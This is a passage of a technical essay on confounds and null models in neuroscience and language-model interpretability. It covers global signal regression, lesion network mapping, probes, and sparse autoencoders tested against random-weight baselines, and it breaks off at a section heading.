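A language model computes all its activations from the text, so the text is a shared cause of them all. Neurons in the same layer can't influence one another while the model reads a given text, because the model computes them in parallel from the output of earlier layers. Every link in a single-layer correlation network like those of Zheng and colleagues must therefore come from a shared cause. The networks can still predict how well GPT-2 will perform, but a link between two neurons is not evidence that they communicate.

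The text can also make two separate systems correlate. Even the unrelated models in *FNF* matched to some degree, probably partly because they had processed the same text, in addition to the effect of searching for the best match. Sun and colleagues compared a model with people who heard the same story, so anything that varied in the story, such as its topic, could have produced the correlation.

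For probes and latents, the main risk is that texts with and without the property of interest also differ in some simpler way. Typical examples follow.

| Surface feature | How it could mislead | A fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | Step-by-step answers are longer than direct ones, so more of their tokens come late in the text | Use tokens from the same positions |
| Word frequency | True statements may mention better-known people and places | Use each name equally often in true and false statements |
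| Prompt length | An instruction to deceive makes the prompt longer | Give honest prompts an instruction of equal length |
| Format | Test questions often have lettered options, and users' questions seldom do | Write every question in both formats |
| Topic | Deceptive examples may be about crime, and honest ones about geography | Cover the same topics in both |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can detect that it is being tested, and trains a probe to separate benchmark questions from questions from real users. If 90% of the benchmark questions and 10% of the users' questions have lettered options, a probe that detects only the options will be right 90% of the time. It will do equally well on held-out questions from the same two sources. Its accuracy will fall to 50% on a set where half of each kind have lettered options.

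Reversing the association is a harder test than balancing it. Suppose 70% of the false statements in a falsehood probe's training data contain "not", compared with 30% of the true ones. A probe that detects only "not" will score 70% on similar data, 50% on balanced data and 30% if the two percentages are swapped. A probe that detects falsehood itself will score about the same on all three. Many probes probably use both, in which case their accuracy will fall without reaching chance, and the size of the fall indicates how much they relied on the word.

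Researchers can also change the surface feature directly, as Bright and Murphy did when they asked volunteers to nod. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* did this by inserting words such as "Wait". Since the researchers chose where to put the words, reasoning could not have caused both the words and the latents' activity. This is strong evidence that those latents respond to wording, though it leaves open whether the model also uses them when it reasons.

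A signal can also remain after a surface cue is removed. In Chen's study, the labels still helped a language model predict activations on randomly cropped text, which lacked the middle-token cue.

Controlling for surface features in a language model is easier than controlling for movement in a brain scan. A researcher knows the exact position of every token and the exact length of every prompt, so the measurement error in the second row of the table of four cases doesn't arise. The researcher can also vary the format of a statement without changing its truth, by presenting it both as an exam question and as a casual message. Topic and style are harder to control for, because neither can be measured with a single number.

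Holding an effect fixed is still a danger. A model may write "Wait" because it has detected a mistake, so comparing only answers with equal numbers of "Wait" could remove part of the reasoning the researcher is looking for. Selecting prompts by the model's answers can also create a false correlation. Suppose a model answers correctly either because it has learned the fact or because the wording gives the answer away. If a researcher keeps only the correct answers, the model will have learned the fact more often for prompts without a giveaway than for prompts with one. A probe trained on this set to detect whether the model has learned a fact may instead learn to detect the absence of a giveaway.

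## Side effects of removing a shared signal

Many scans come with no record of breathing or alertness, so researchers often estimate such shared influences from the scan itself. In global signal regression, they average the signal over all voxels in the brain, then subtract from each voxel the part that this average predicts. This removes much of the noise that affects the whole brain, but it also forces some regions to look as if they work against each other.

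### Why some correlations must turn negative

Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) be the signal of voxel *i* at time *t*, minus its own average over the scan. With *N* voxels, the global signal *g*(*t*) is the sum of these signals divided by *N*. For each voxel, regression finds the multiple of *g* that fits best and leaves a remainder, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\sum_t g(t)\,s_i(t)}{\sum_t g(t)^2},\qquad x_i(t)=s_i(t)-\beta_i\,g(t)$$

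Averaging *s*<sub>*i*</sub> over all voxels gives *g*, so averaging the coefficients gives the sum of *g*² divided by itself, which is 1. The *N* coefficients therefore add up to *N*. The original signals add up to *N* times *g*(*t*), so

$$\sum_i x_i(t)=N g(t)-N g(t)=0$$

At every moment, each remainder is the exact opposite of all the others combined. Its covariances with them must therefore add up to minus its own variance:

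$$\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{cov}(x_i,x_j)=-\operatorname{var}(x_i)$$

If any of a voxel's signal remains after the shared signal is removed, what remains has positive variance, so it must have a negative covariance, and therefore a negative correlation, with at least one other voxel.

Murphy, Birn and colleagues published the proof in 2009, in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*. They also concluded that a voxel's correlations with all the others can't add up to more than zero. That is slightly too strong, because the sum can be positive with four or more voxels of unequal variance. Some of the correlations must still be negative.

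Suppose three voxels are built like *X* and *Y* in the shared-driver example, so that every pair correlates at 0.5 only because of the driver. Their average contains the driver plus a third of each voxel's own noise. All three regression coefficients are 1, so regression subtracts the average from each voxel. If the signals at one moment are 5, 3 and 1, the remainders are 2, 0 and −2. This removes the driver, but every pair now correlates at −0.5.

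With *N* such voxels, the correlation is −1/(*N* − 1), which is only −0.0025 for 400 voxels. But real brain regions are not independent. A few large networks can dominate the average, which can make the forced negative correlations substantial.

### Two networks that seemed opposed

When activity in the default mode network falls during a demanding task, activity in attention regions usually rises. *The human brain is intrinsically organized into dynamic, anticorrelated functional networks* (Fox, Snyder and colleagues, 2005) used global signal regression and found the same opposition in people at rest. It proposed that this opposition was part of how the brain is organised.

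Murphy and colleagues tested this on resting scans of 12 people, using a region at the centre of the default mode network as the reference. Before regression, no one had more than 0.6% of voxels with a clearly negative correlation to that region, but afterwards the average was about 5%. The correlation between the average signals of the two "opposed" networks ranged from −0.51 to 0.62 across people before regression and averaged −0.71 afterwards. The −0.71 is partly circular, because the researchers had defined the second network as the voxels that correlated negatively after regression. But this makes the earlier figures stronger evidence, because even in these voxels, most people had positive correlations with the reference region before regression.

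They also had eight people watch a flashing checkerboard while holding their breath at intervals, which raises the signal throughout the brain. If regression removed only the effect of breath-holding, the maps should have matched the map from a scan without breath-holding. The visual cortex stayed positively correlated with itself, but the regions with negative correlations changed with the timing of the breath-holding.

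Fox, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *The Global Signal and Observed Anticorrelated Resting State Brain Networks*, confirmed that regression must produce negative correlations, but argued that the anticorrelated networks were not merely an artifact of it. They found some anticorrelation before regression, and the pattern was consistent across people. The mathematics doesn't determine where the negative values appear, so their consistent location needs another explanation. Murphy and colleagues noted that voxels with low correlations before regression also had low ones afterwards, so a negative value may only mean that two regions have less in common than most, not that they oppose each other.

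Evidence from other methods is mixed. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (Murphy and Fox, 2017) is a review by the lead researchers on the two sides. It describes a study of awake rats that found an anticorrelation between two brain regions both with and without the regression. Recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human brain supported some anticorrelations, but others appeared only in the fMRI data after regression.

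### One difference between groups becomes three

Saad, Gotts and colleagues (2012), in *Trouble at Rest*, considered the argument over anticorrelated networks a distraction from a worse problem. When researchers compare patients with healthy people, as they often do, the regression can make a difference in one connection appear in all the others. In the paper's simulation, two groups had the same three brain regions, but regions 1 and 2 were connected only in group B. The table shows a simplified version, with regions of equal size and variance and a true correlation of 0.5 between regions 1 and 2 in group B.

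| Pair of regions | Group A, true | Group B, true | Group A, after regression | Group B, after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

A researcher who saw only the last two columns would conclude that group B has a stronger connection between regions 1 and 2 and weaker connections to region 3. Only the stronger connection is real, and its correlation now has the wrong sign.

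In another simulation by Saad and colleagues, the groups differed only in the strength of the shared background signal, and the regression correctly removed the difference. When one group had more random noise in each voxel, the regression didn't help. They thought real groups would seldom differ in the background alone.

They used no real scans, because nobody knows the true correlations in a real brain. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) then reported in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* that, in scans of autistic people and a comparison group, the regression changed which connections ranked as strongest and reversed the direction of group differences. This shows that the choice to use the regression matters in practice, but the scans alone can't establish which version was right.

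### Agreement on the mathematics, not on the practice

Murphy and Fox agreed in 2017 that the regression always produces negative values, that the global signal contains both noise and brain activity, and that no single way of processing resting scans reveals the brain's true organisation. They also noted that the regression removes some of the effects of movement and breathing, and often brings correlations closer to the known anatomy. They advised particular care when comparing groups that differ in noise or in network structure.

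Reviewers often ask researchers to repeat an analysis without the regression. Murphy and Fox considered this useful but warned that the outcome can be hard to interpret. If a result disappears without the regression, the regression may have created it or may have removed noise that was hiding it. Other ways of removing global noise usually give similar results, so a finding that appears with several of them is less likely to be an artifact of the regression. It could still be an artifact of noise removal, because every method changes the correlations somewhat.

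Global signal regression "continues to generate controversy", according to a 2025 review, *Resting-state functional magnetic resonance imaging*. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction* cites an earlier analysis in which an ICA-based cleaning program left brain-wide fluctuations caused by breathing in the data, and only global signal regression removed them. But *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* (2019) found that people differ in how strongly the global signal appears in each region, and that these differences are related to their psychological functioning and life outcomes. Removing the signal might therefore also remove information that researchers want to study.

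*Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals* (Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines what the global signal consists of, using scans of people whose heart rate, breathing and brain waves were recorded at the same time. The global signal correlated at about 0.6 with heart rate and breathing, and at about −0.1 with the strength of brain waves. Regressing out the global signal reduced connectivity patterns related to heart rate and breathing, but had no significant effect on those related to brain waves.

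This favours the regression, but less strongly than it first appears. The researchers fitted the delayed effect of heart rate and breathing to the same global signal they then compared it with, but used a standard response curve for brain waves, which probably widened the gap. They also acknowledge that, with only 11 people in the analysis, they could have missed a moderate loss of brain activity.

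### How correcting for movement let breathing in

Scrubbing had a different side effect. Discarding every frame above a fixed displacement also threw away good data, because breathing can look like head movement. When a person breathes, the moving chest slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, and the image of the brain shifts even if the head stays still. Realignment software records this shift as head movement. In *Correction of respiratory artifacts in MRI head motion estimates* (2020), Damien Fair and colleagues showed that much of this apparent movement came with no loss of image quality. *Filtering respiratory motion artifact from resting state fMRI data* found the same in infants and toddlers, where many frames exceeded the usual limit of 0.2 millimetres but the signal was not visibly disrupted.

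Fair and colleagues filtered out fluctuations at the frequency of breathing from the movement estimates before deciding which frames to discard, which improved the quality of the processed data. *Removal of high frequency contamination from motion estimates in single-band fMRI* (2020), a study of older, slower scanning methods, found that a similar filter saved a substantial amount of data in most datasets and reduced the influence of movement on connectivity. False movement was more common in older, heavier and less fit people, so without the filter researchers would tend to discard more good data from these groups than from others.

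Researchers had known for years that breathing affects fMRI, and had methods for dealing with it. Colaço uses the episode to explain why correcting one artefact can produce another. A correction changes the experiment, and it may alter more than its target. The tool may be too imprecise, in which case a better one would affect only its target. Or the two disturbances may be so entangled that no correction can change one without the other. In either case, Colaço argues, researchers need to know how a correction works, as well as that a confounder is present and that the correction reduces it, so that they can predict what else it will change.

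The filter's success suggests that the original correction was not selective enough. But breathing also makes the head nod slightly, so the false movement can't be completely separated from the real movement, and a filter at the breathing frequency removes some of the real movement from the estimates too.

### Shared directions and extreme units in language models

Language model activations have shared components too. In many models, the activation vectors of all tokens point partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about. Models also have a few units (single numbers in the residual stream) with extreme values, which often peak at the first token of a text. Researchers commonly compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. In the last layer of GPT-2, even unrelated words tend to have a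 similarity close to 1.

One extreme unit is enough to cause this. Suppose that one of 768 units equals 100 at every token, while the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated tokens will then have a similarity of about 0.93.

Analysts can remove shared components in several ways, which are easy to confuse because more than one is called "subtracting the mean".

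| Operation | Similarity between tokens | Linear probe | Correlations between units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each unit's average over all tokens | Can change greatly | Can make the same predictions, if it has a constant term | Unchanged |
| Subtract the average over all units at each token | Can change | Loses only that average | Some must be negative |
| Delete the leading principal components | Usually falls if a shared direction dominated | Loses whatever those components carried | Can change greatly |

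These consequences follow from algebra, and the numerical examples use invented values. They show what each operation can do, but not whether or how much it has distorted any published finding about a language model.

Subtracting each unit's average over tokens lowers the similarity from 0.93 to about zero in the example above, but it works badly if the extreme values occur at only a few tokens. If the unit equals 3,000 at the first token of each 100-token text and zero everywhere else, its average is 30, so the subtraction sets it to −30 at every token after the first. This raises the similarity between two unrelated tokens from about zero to 0.54. Leaving out the first token of each text avoids the problem.

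The sum-to-zero rule also applies to this operation, with tokens in place of voxels. The effect is negligible among 10,000 tokens, but researchers often compare the averages of a few groups. If they take equal numbers of true and false statements and subtract the overall average, the average vector for true statements will be the opposite of the one for false statements. Their similarity of −1 is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the model represents truth and falsehood as opposites. If researchers compare three emotions whose averages are equally far apart, every pair will have a similarity of −0.5 after the subtraction.

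Subtracting each unit's average doesn't change the correlations between units, because Pearson's formula already subtracts it. But a single extreme token can still distort them. If two unrelated units that otherwise have a standard deviation of 1 both reach 100 at one token in a thousand, their correlation is about 0.91. In a network like those of Zheng and colleagues, that one token could make such units look like hubs. Recomputing the network without the first token would test this.

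Subtracting the average over units is closer to global signal regression. GPT-2 does this to every token in layer normalisation, which comes before each attention and MLP computation. The model subtracts the average of the token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each unit. Before the scale and shift, the numbers add up to zero at every token, so each unit's covariances with the others add up to minus its own variance, as they do for voxels.

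If the 768 units are independent and equally variable, the forced correlation is only about −0.001. But if one unit's fluctuations are 500 times as large as those of each other unit, it dominates the average, and subtracting that average gives the other 767 units a common component. Before the division by the standard deviation, each ordinary unit then has a correlation of about −0.55 with the extreme unit and about 0.30 with every other ordinary unit, even though all the units were independent to begin with. An analyst who recorded activations at this point would find one large network and a single unit opposed to it.

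Qwen2.5 uses a variant of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the average over units. In such a model, that average has no clear meaning. Someone could reverse the sign of any unit in the residual stream, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and get a model that behaves identically but has a different average. Every correlation between that unit and another would also change sign. A negative correlation between two of these units therefore can't show that they oppose each other as two brain networks might.

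Saad and colleagues' objection to global signal regression also applies to deleting leading principal components, the directions of greatest variation. They warned that a component calculated from the signals under study may mix those signals with noise, and that removing it then distorts the correlations. With only two units, for example, deleting one component leaves a single direction of variation, so if both units still vary, their correlation is exactly 1 or −1.

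A linear probe also loses any information that lay along the deleted directions. In a collection of English and French texts, for example, the difference between the languages could well be the largest source of variation, and a probe for language might fail after the deletion even though the model still distinguishes the two. Extreme units can also dominate the leading components, so deleting those components makes weaker patterns easier to see. But the model may depend on some of what an analyst deletes as noise, since disabling the most active neurons did so much damage in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

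## Methods that give the same answer for random input

A large shared component can distort individual correlations, and it can also dominate a method's output so much that the result hardly depends on the input. A method is non-specific if it returns a plausible result for any input, even input that lacks the effect under study. Its result may accurately describe, for example, the average brain or the words in a text, but it is not evidence for the researcher's claim.

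Correcting for multiple tests removed the dead salmon's apparent brain activity, but it doesn't fix a method that gives the same answer for random input, because such a method can produce large effects. A bigger sample or held-out data doesn't help either, since the same result comes back each time. A researcher can detect the problem by running the whole analysis on a null model, a version of the data or system without the effect, and comparing the results with the original ones.

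### What each null model keeps

Every null model keeps some properties of the original and destroys others. The comparison shows only whether the destroyed properties matter to the result.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The measurements and their correlations with one another | The link between measurements and labels |
| Relocated lesions | The number, size and shape of the damaged areas | Their positions in the brain |
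| Rewired connectivity | How many links each region has | Which regions the links join |
| Random weights | The texts and the model's architecture | Everything the model learned |
| Random weights with the original embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | What the layers learned |
| Random directions in a sparse autoencoder | The model and its activations | The directions the autoencoder learned |

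Suppose a probe identifies positive film reviews with 70% accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 50% with shuffled labels, so the activations carry information about sentiment. But it still scores 68% on a model with random weights, so nearly all of this information is available without training the model. A researcher who ran only the shuffled-label test could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model learned this information in training.

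### Lesion network mapping

In 2026, brain researchers began a dispute about non-specificity in lesion network mapping. A lesion is an area of damage, for example from a stroke. Patients with the same symptom often have lesions in different places, and the method looks for a network that connects those places. It needs no recordings of the patients' brain activity:

1. Mark each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain.
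2. In resting-state scans of about 1,000 healthy people, correlate the signal at the lesion's location with the signal at every other voxel, and combine the results into one map per lesion.
3. Average the maps of all the lesions, or count the share of lesions that have a strong connection to each voxel.

The voxels with the highest values make up the symptom's network.

According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* (2026), more than 200 studies and at least seven ongoing clinical trials rely on these maps. Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, became suspicious in December 2024 while using the method to study schizophrenia, because the published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. He then found similar maps for migraine, insomnia and vertigo, and told The Transmitter that he could never find a link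 between psychosis and migraine.

### Why many lesions give one map

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) showed in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the whole procedure amounts to one matrix multiplication. For a brain divided into *R* regions, let *C* be the *R*-by-*R* matrix of average correlations between the regions in healthy people. The map for a lesion in region *i* is then row *i* of *C*.

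Let *M* be a matrix with one row per patient, containing a 1 in the column of the damaged region and 0 elsewhere. The product *MC* stacks the patients' maps on top of one another, and the group map is their sum. Its value for region *r* is

$$\text{LNM}_r=\sum_{s=1}^{S}(MC)_{s,r}=\sum_{i=1}^{R}n_i\,C_{i,r}$$

where *S* is the number of patients and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of lesions in region *i*. Studies that use the same healthy scans share the same *C*, so only the lesion counts differ between symptoms. If the lesions are spread evenly, every *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the same, and the map is proportional to the row sums of *C*. A region's row sum is its total connectivity with the rest of the brain, and says nothing about any symptom.

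This version replaces a statistical test across the healthy people with a simple average, but this makes little difference to the maps. For 200 lesions, half real and half synthetic, they correlated at 0.96 on average with those from standard software.

A hypothetical brain with three regions shows how the maps converge. Region A correlates with B at 0.7 and with C at 0.6, B and C correlate at 0.1, and each region correlates with itself at 1.

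| Lesions | Map value, A | Map value, B | Map value, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, in B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| One patient, in C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Ten patients: 4 in A, 3 in B, 3 in C | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ten patients: 2 in A, 3 in B, 5 in C | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Ten patients: 5 in B, 5 in C | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Row sums divided by three | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The single-patient maps look nothing alike, but region A has the highest value in all three group maps, even when no patient has a lesion there. The method does identify a region connected to all the lesions, but A would have the highest value for almost any mixture of lesions because it has the strongest connections overall.

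Real brains have far more regions. The average of a random sample of rows still approaches the average of all rows quickly as the sample grows, because the regions belong to a few large networks and many rows are alike. In simulations by van den Heuvel and colleagues, maps from ten scattered lesions correlated with the row sums at more than 0.44, and maps from 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for a study, at more than 0.62. If the lesions cluster in one place, the map instead resembles the network that contains them.

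About 16% of the reviewed studies used a variant that correlates each voxel's connectivity with the severity of the patients' symptoms. This amounts to multiplying each patient's row by a standardised symptom score and then adding the rows. Standardised scores add up to zero, so anything common to all the rows cancels out. But the result is still a weighted sum of rows from the same matrix, and it tends to follow the main way those rows differ. Several published maps of this type had absolute correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 with the first principal component of *C*.

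### Random lesions and a rewired brain

To see how far the published maps agree, van den Heuvel and colleagues searched for studies that used or discussed the method. They found 201, covering 101 conditions, and reanalysed 102 maps from 72 of them. The same areas, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74% of the maps. In a test that allows for the smoothness of brain maps, 78 of the 102 maps were significantly related to the row sums.

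Next the researchers changed the inputs. One published network came from lesions that disrupt agency, the sense of controlling one's own actions. They moved these lesions to random locations 1,000 times, and the resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. When they replaced the lesions behind a published addiction network with 100 lesions from patients with a mixture of symptoms, the new map correlated with the original at 0.93. They also rewired the connectivity matrix while keeping each region's number of links the same. Four published maps correlated at 0.66 to 0.94 with their rewired versions, as expected if the maps mainly reflect the matrix's row sums.

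The usual significance test does little to prevent this. It tests whether the connection between a lesion's location and a voxel differs from zero across 1,000 healthy people. With a sample that large, 64% of voxels passed the common threshold when the lesions were synthetic. Passing means that healthy people have the connection, so the test doesn't measure what the patients share.

These results are a serious problem for the individual maps concerned, but they don't show that all the maps are the same. The average correlation between published maps was 0.40, ignoring the sign, so a typical pair shares about 16% of its variation. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also reported that nine basic properties of the matrix explain 93% of the variation within maps, and concluded that the maps contain no substantive information beyond those properties. But those properties include the brain's main networks.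 If lesions that impair vision mapped neatly onto the visual network, the properties would explain the resulting map very well, even though it would be specific to vision.

### Comparison with other symptoms

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School, who both use the method, replied that good studies already deal with the overlap through specificity testing, which compares the lesion maps for one symptom with those for other symptoms (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data with neuroimaging statisticians and concluded that the findings were specific to each condition. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) uses a typical specificity test, comparing lesions linked to aggression with 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes.

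The three-region example shows why this can work. The ten patients have two lesions in A, three in B and five in C. Subtracting the row averages from their map leaves −0.06 for A, −0.11 for B and 0.08 for C. Region A no longer stands out, and C, which has half the lesions, ranks first, because the subtraction has removed what any even spread of lesions would produce.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues consider such tests largely redundant. The map for a large mixed comparison group is close to the row sums, so in their view the test re-examines the same signal against a different baseline. But if row sums are the non-specific part of the map, they are the right baseline. A better objection is that the remainder can reflect only where the lesions were and how those locations are connected in healthy people. The method's only data on the patients are their lesion locations and, in some studies,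 their symptom scores.

Researchers outside the two groups see merit on both sides. František Váša of King's College London told Askham that the critique raised real concerns but did not show that the maps lack condition-specific information. Janine Bijsterbosch of Washington University in St. Louis reviewed the critique for the journal. She and her colleagues found that symptom-based maps for unrelated conditions also converge on a similar pattern, and she thinks the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. Fox acknowledged that his group had never published a clear guide to the full analysis, so readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity tests.

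### Relocated lesions as a null model

A researcher can also compare the real lesions with random ones. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* (2026) tested 21 cases against both 97 lesions that cause other symptoms and randomly placed areas of the same size.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues compared the 78 maps for which they had lesion data with maps made from random lesions. Seventy did not stand out from the random maps, even at a lenient threshold. They also doubt that this comparison can work in principle, because random lesions always give similar maps and so don't cover a meaningful range of alternatives. That doubt seems misplaced, because a null model is supposed to show what the method returns when there is no effect. If random lesions always give nearly the same map, a small departure from it is easier to detect, though it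 may not matter to patients.

Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash proposed null models for the method in 2026. Cui, Zhu and colleagues developed a similar test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (2026). They move each lesion to a random position but keep its size, its shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. Lesions that cluster anywhere give a map that departs from the row sums, so if the test didn't preserve overlap, clustering alone could make a map look significant.

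They repeated this 10,000 times for each symptom and kept only the voxels where the real map beat all the random ones.

| Lesions | Number | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the main relay from the eyes |
| Amnesia | 43 | Cingulate cortex and hippocampus |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen |
| Migraine | 11 | Nothing |
| Mixed symptoms | 100 | Nothing |
| Synthetic lesions | 100 | Nothing |

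The surviving regions are plausible, since the hippocampus is essential for memory and other studies have found differences in the putamen of people who stutter. The null results for mixed and synthetic lesions are just as important, because the ordinary method had found high overlap in both. The migraine result is harder to interpret because the data consisted of 11 locations where earlier studies had found reduced grey matter, which may be too few to reveal a real network under such a strict criterion.

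Cui and colleagues also separated related conditions by regressing out what the conditions' maps had in common. This reduced the correlations between maps for three working-memory tasks from 0.71–0.80 to zero. The drop is partly automatic, because regressing out a shared average lowers correlations, as global signal regression does. The researchers' permutation test is more convincing, because they shuffled the labels and repeated the regression 10,000 times, so the null maps went through the same distortion.

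Their findings and the critique are fairly easy to reconcile, because both groups found some maps that differed from those made with random lesions and some that didn't. In the critique, eight of 78 maps differed. A published lesion network therefore needs to be compared with random lesions before anyone uses it to choose a treatment target.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Random lesions give an orderly map because the connectivity matrix comes from real brains. A language model with random weights can similarly give orderly results because the text it processes is real.

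In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia research models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of each model. The first version had the model's weights from before training. The second had new random weights, drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones. The third also had new weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

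A language model wrote a label for each of 100 randomly chosen latents per autoencoder, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages fitted the label. Scores for trained and untrained models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it often can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

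The control also suggests why untrained models score so well. In an untrained model, the same token still gets the same embedding each time it appears. Suppose an input vector *x* is a sum of a few items from a dictionary *D*, with weights *z* that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx=W(Dz)=(WD)z$$

The directions change from *D* to *WD*, but the same few items stay active, so an autoencoder can still find a latent for a particular word. Real models also contain nonlinear steps, and in the study's toy experiments a small random network made its inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

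One high-scoring latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was most active on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model that labelled the latents described this one as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that label would think that the untrained model had a concept of authority.

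Another measure, the entropy of a latent's activity, did distinguish trained models from untrained ones. It measures how widely the activity is spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds only to "Stark" and three bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. It rose in later layers of trained models, while in untrained models it was generally lower and did not rise. High entropy alone proves little, since the control with random embeddings had the highest values. But in the largest model, only the trained version had latents that both responded to many tokens and fitted their labels well.

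### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the model. An autoencoder learns an encoder, which determines which latents an activation vector switches on, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one part at random values and trained only the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

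The table shows results for one type of autoencoder with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. Chance accuracy is 0.50. The editing score measures how well one can change a single fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
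|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders and that current metrics can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is well supported, because a score of 0.72 on the probing test is weak evidence of learned directions if a random decoder reaches 0.69. They suggest that a large dictionary inflates this score by itself, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

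"Match" overstates the result. The study's summary compares the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline in the table did comparably well on all three. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

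The mildest baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions still have plenty of room to learn. The researchers calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is below one in 10<sup>315</sup>. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a feature it learns, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in this model.

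The label scores also need careful interpretation, because they depend on which passages activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. When the decoder was kept near random, the label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder, but the encoder trained freely in both cases. A random encoder is a stricter test of labels, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is still striking for random latents, although their input was the activations of a trained model.

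In another experiment, the researchers generated data from known features so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. Each vector had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

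### Probes and a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. Let *T*<sub>obs</sub> be the result for the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher gives the network new random weights *B* times, trains a new probe each time, and records the results *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*B*</sub>. The p-value is

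$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". If training made no difference, the trained model would be one more random draw, equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 results, so the formula adds 1 to both the top and the bottom. With 100 random networks, the p-value is 0.0099 if none of them equals the trained model, and 0.079 if seven do.

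The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, two with BERT and one with a small Pythia model.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| The part of speech of each word | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| The latitude and longitude of places | Much better | Significantly better by the final layers |

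For sentiment, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over a sentence and trained probes on 1,000 sentences. A random network gives every word a recognisable vector, so the average still reflects which words the sentence contains. A probe can then learn from labelled examples that words like "terrible" go with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. BERT may still compute something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though it did not reach significance.

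In the geography task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this share fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. The geographical probe that Zheng and colleagues trained on GPT-2 accounted for about half of the variation. If GPT-2 resembles Pythia, most of that may come from the embeddings rather than from anything the layers compute.

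### The gain over the baseline

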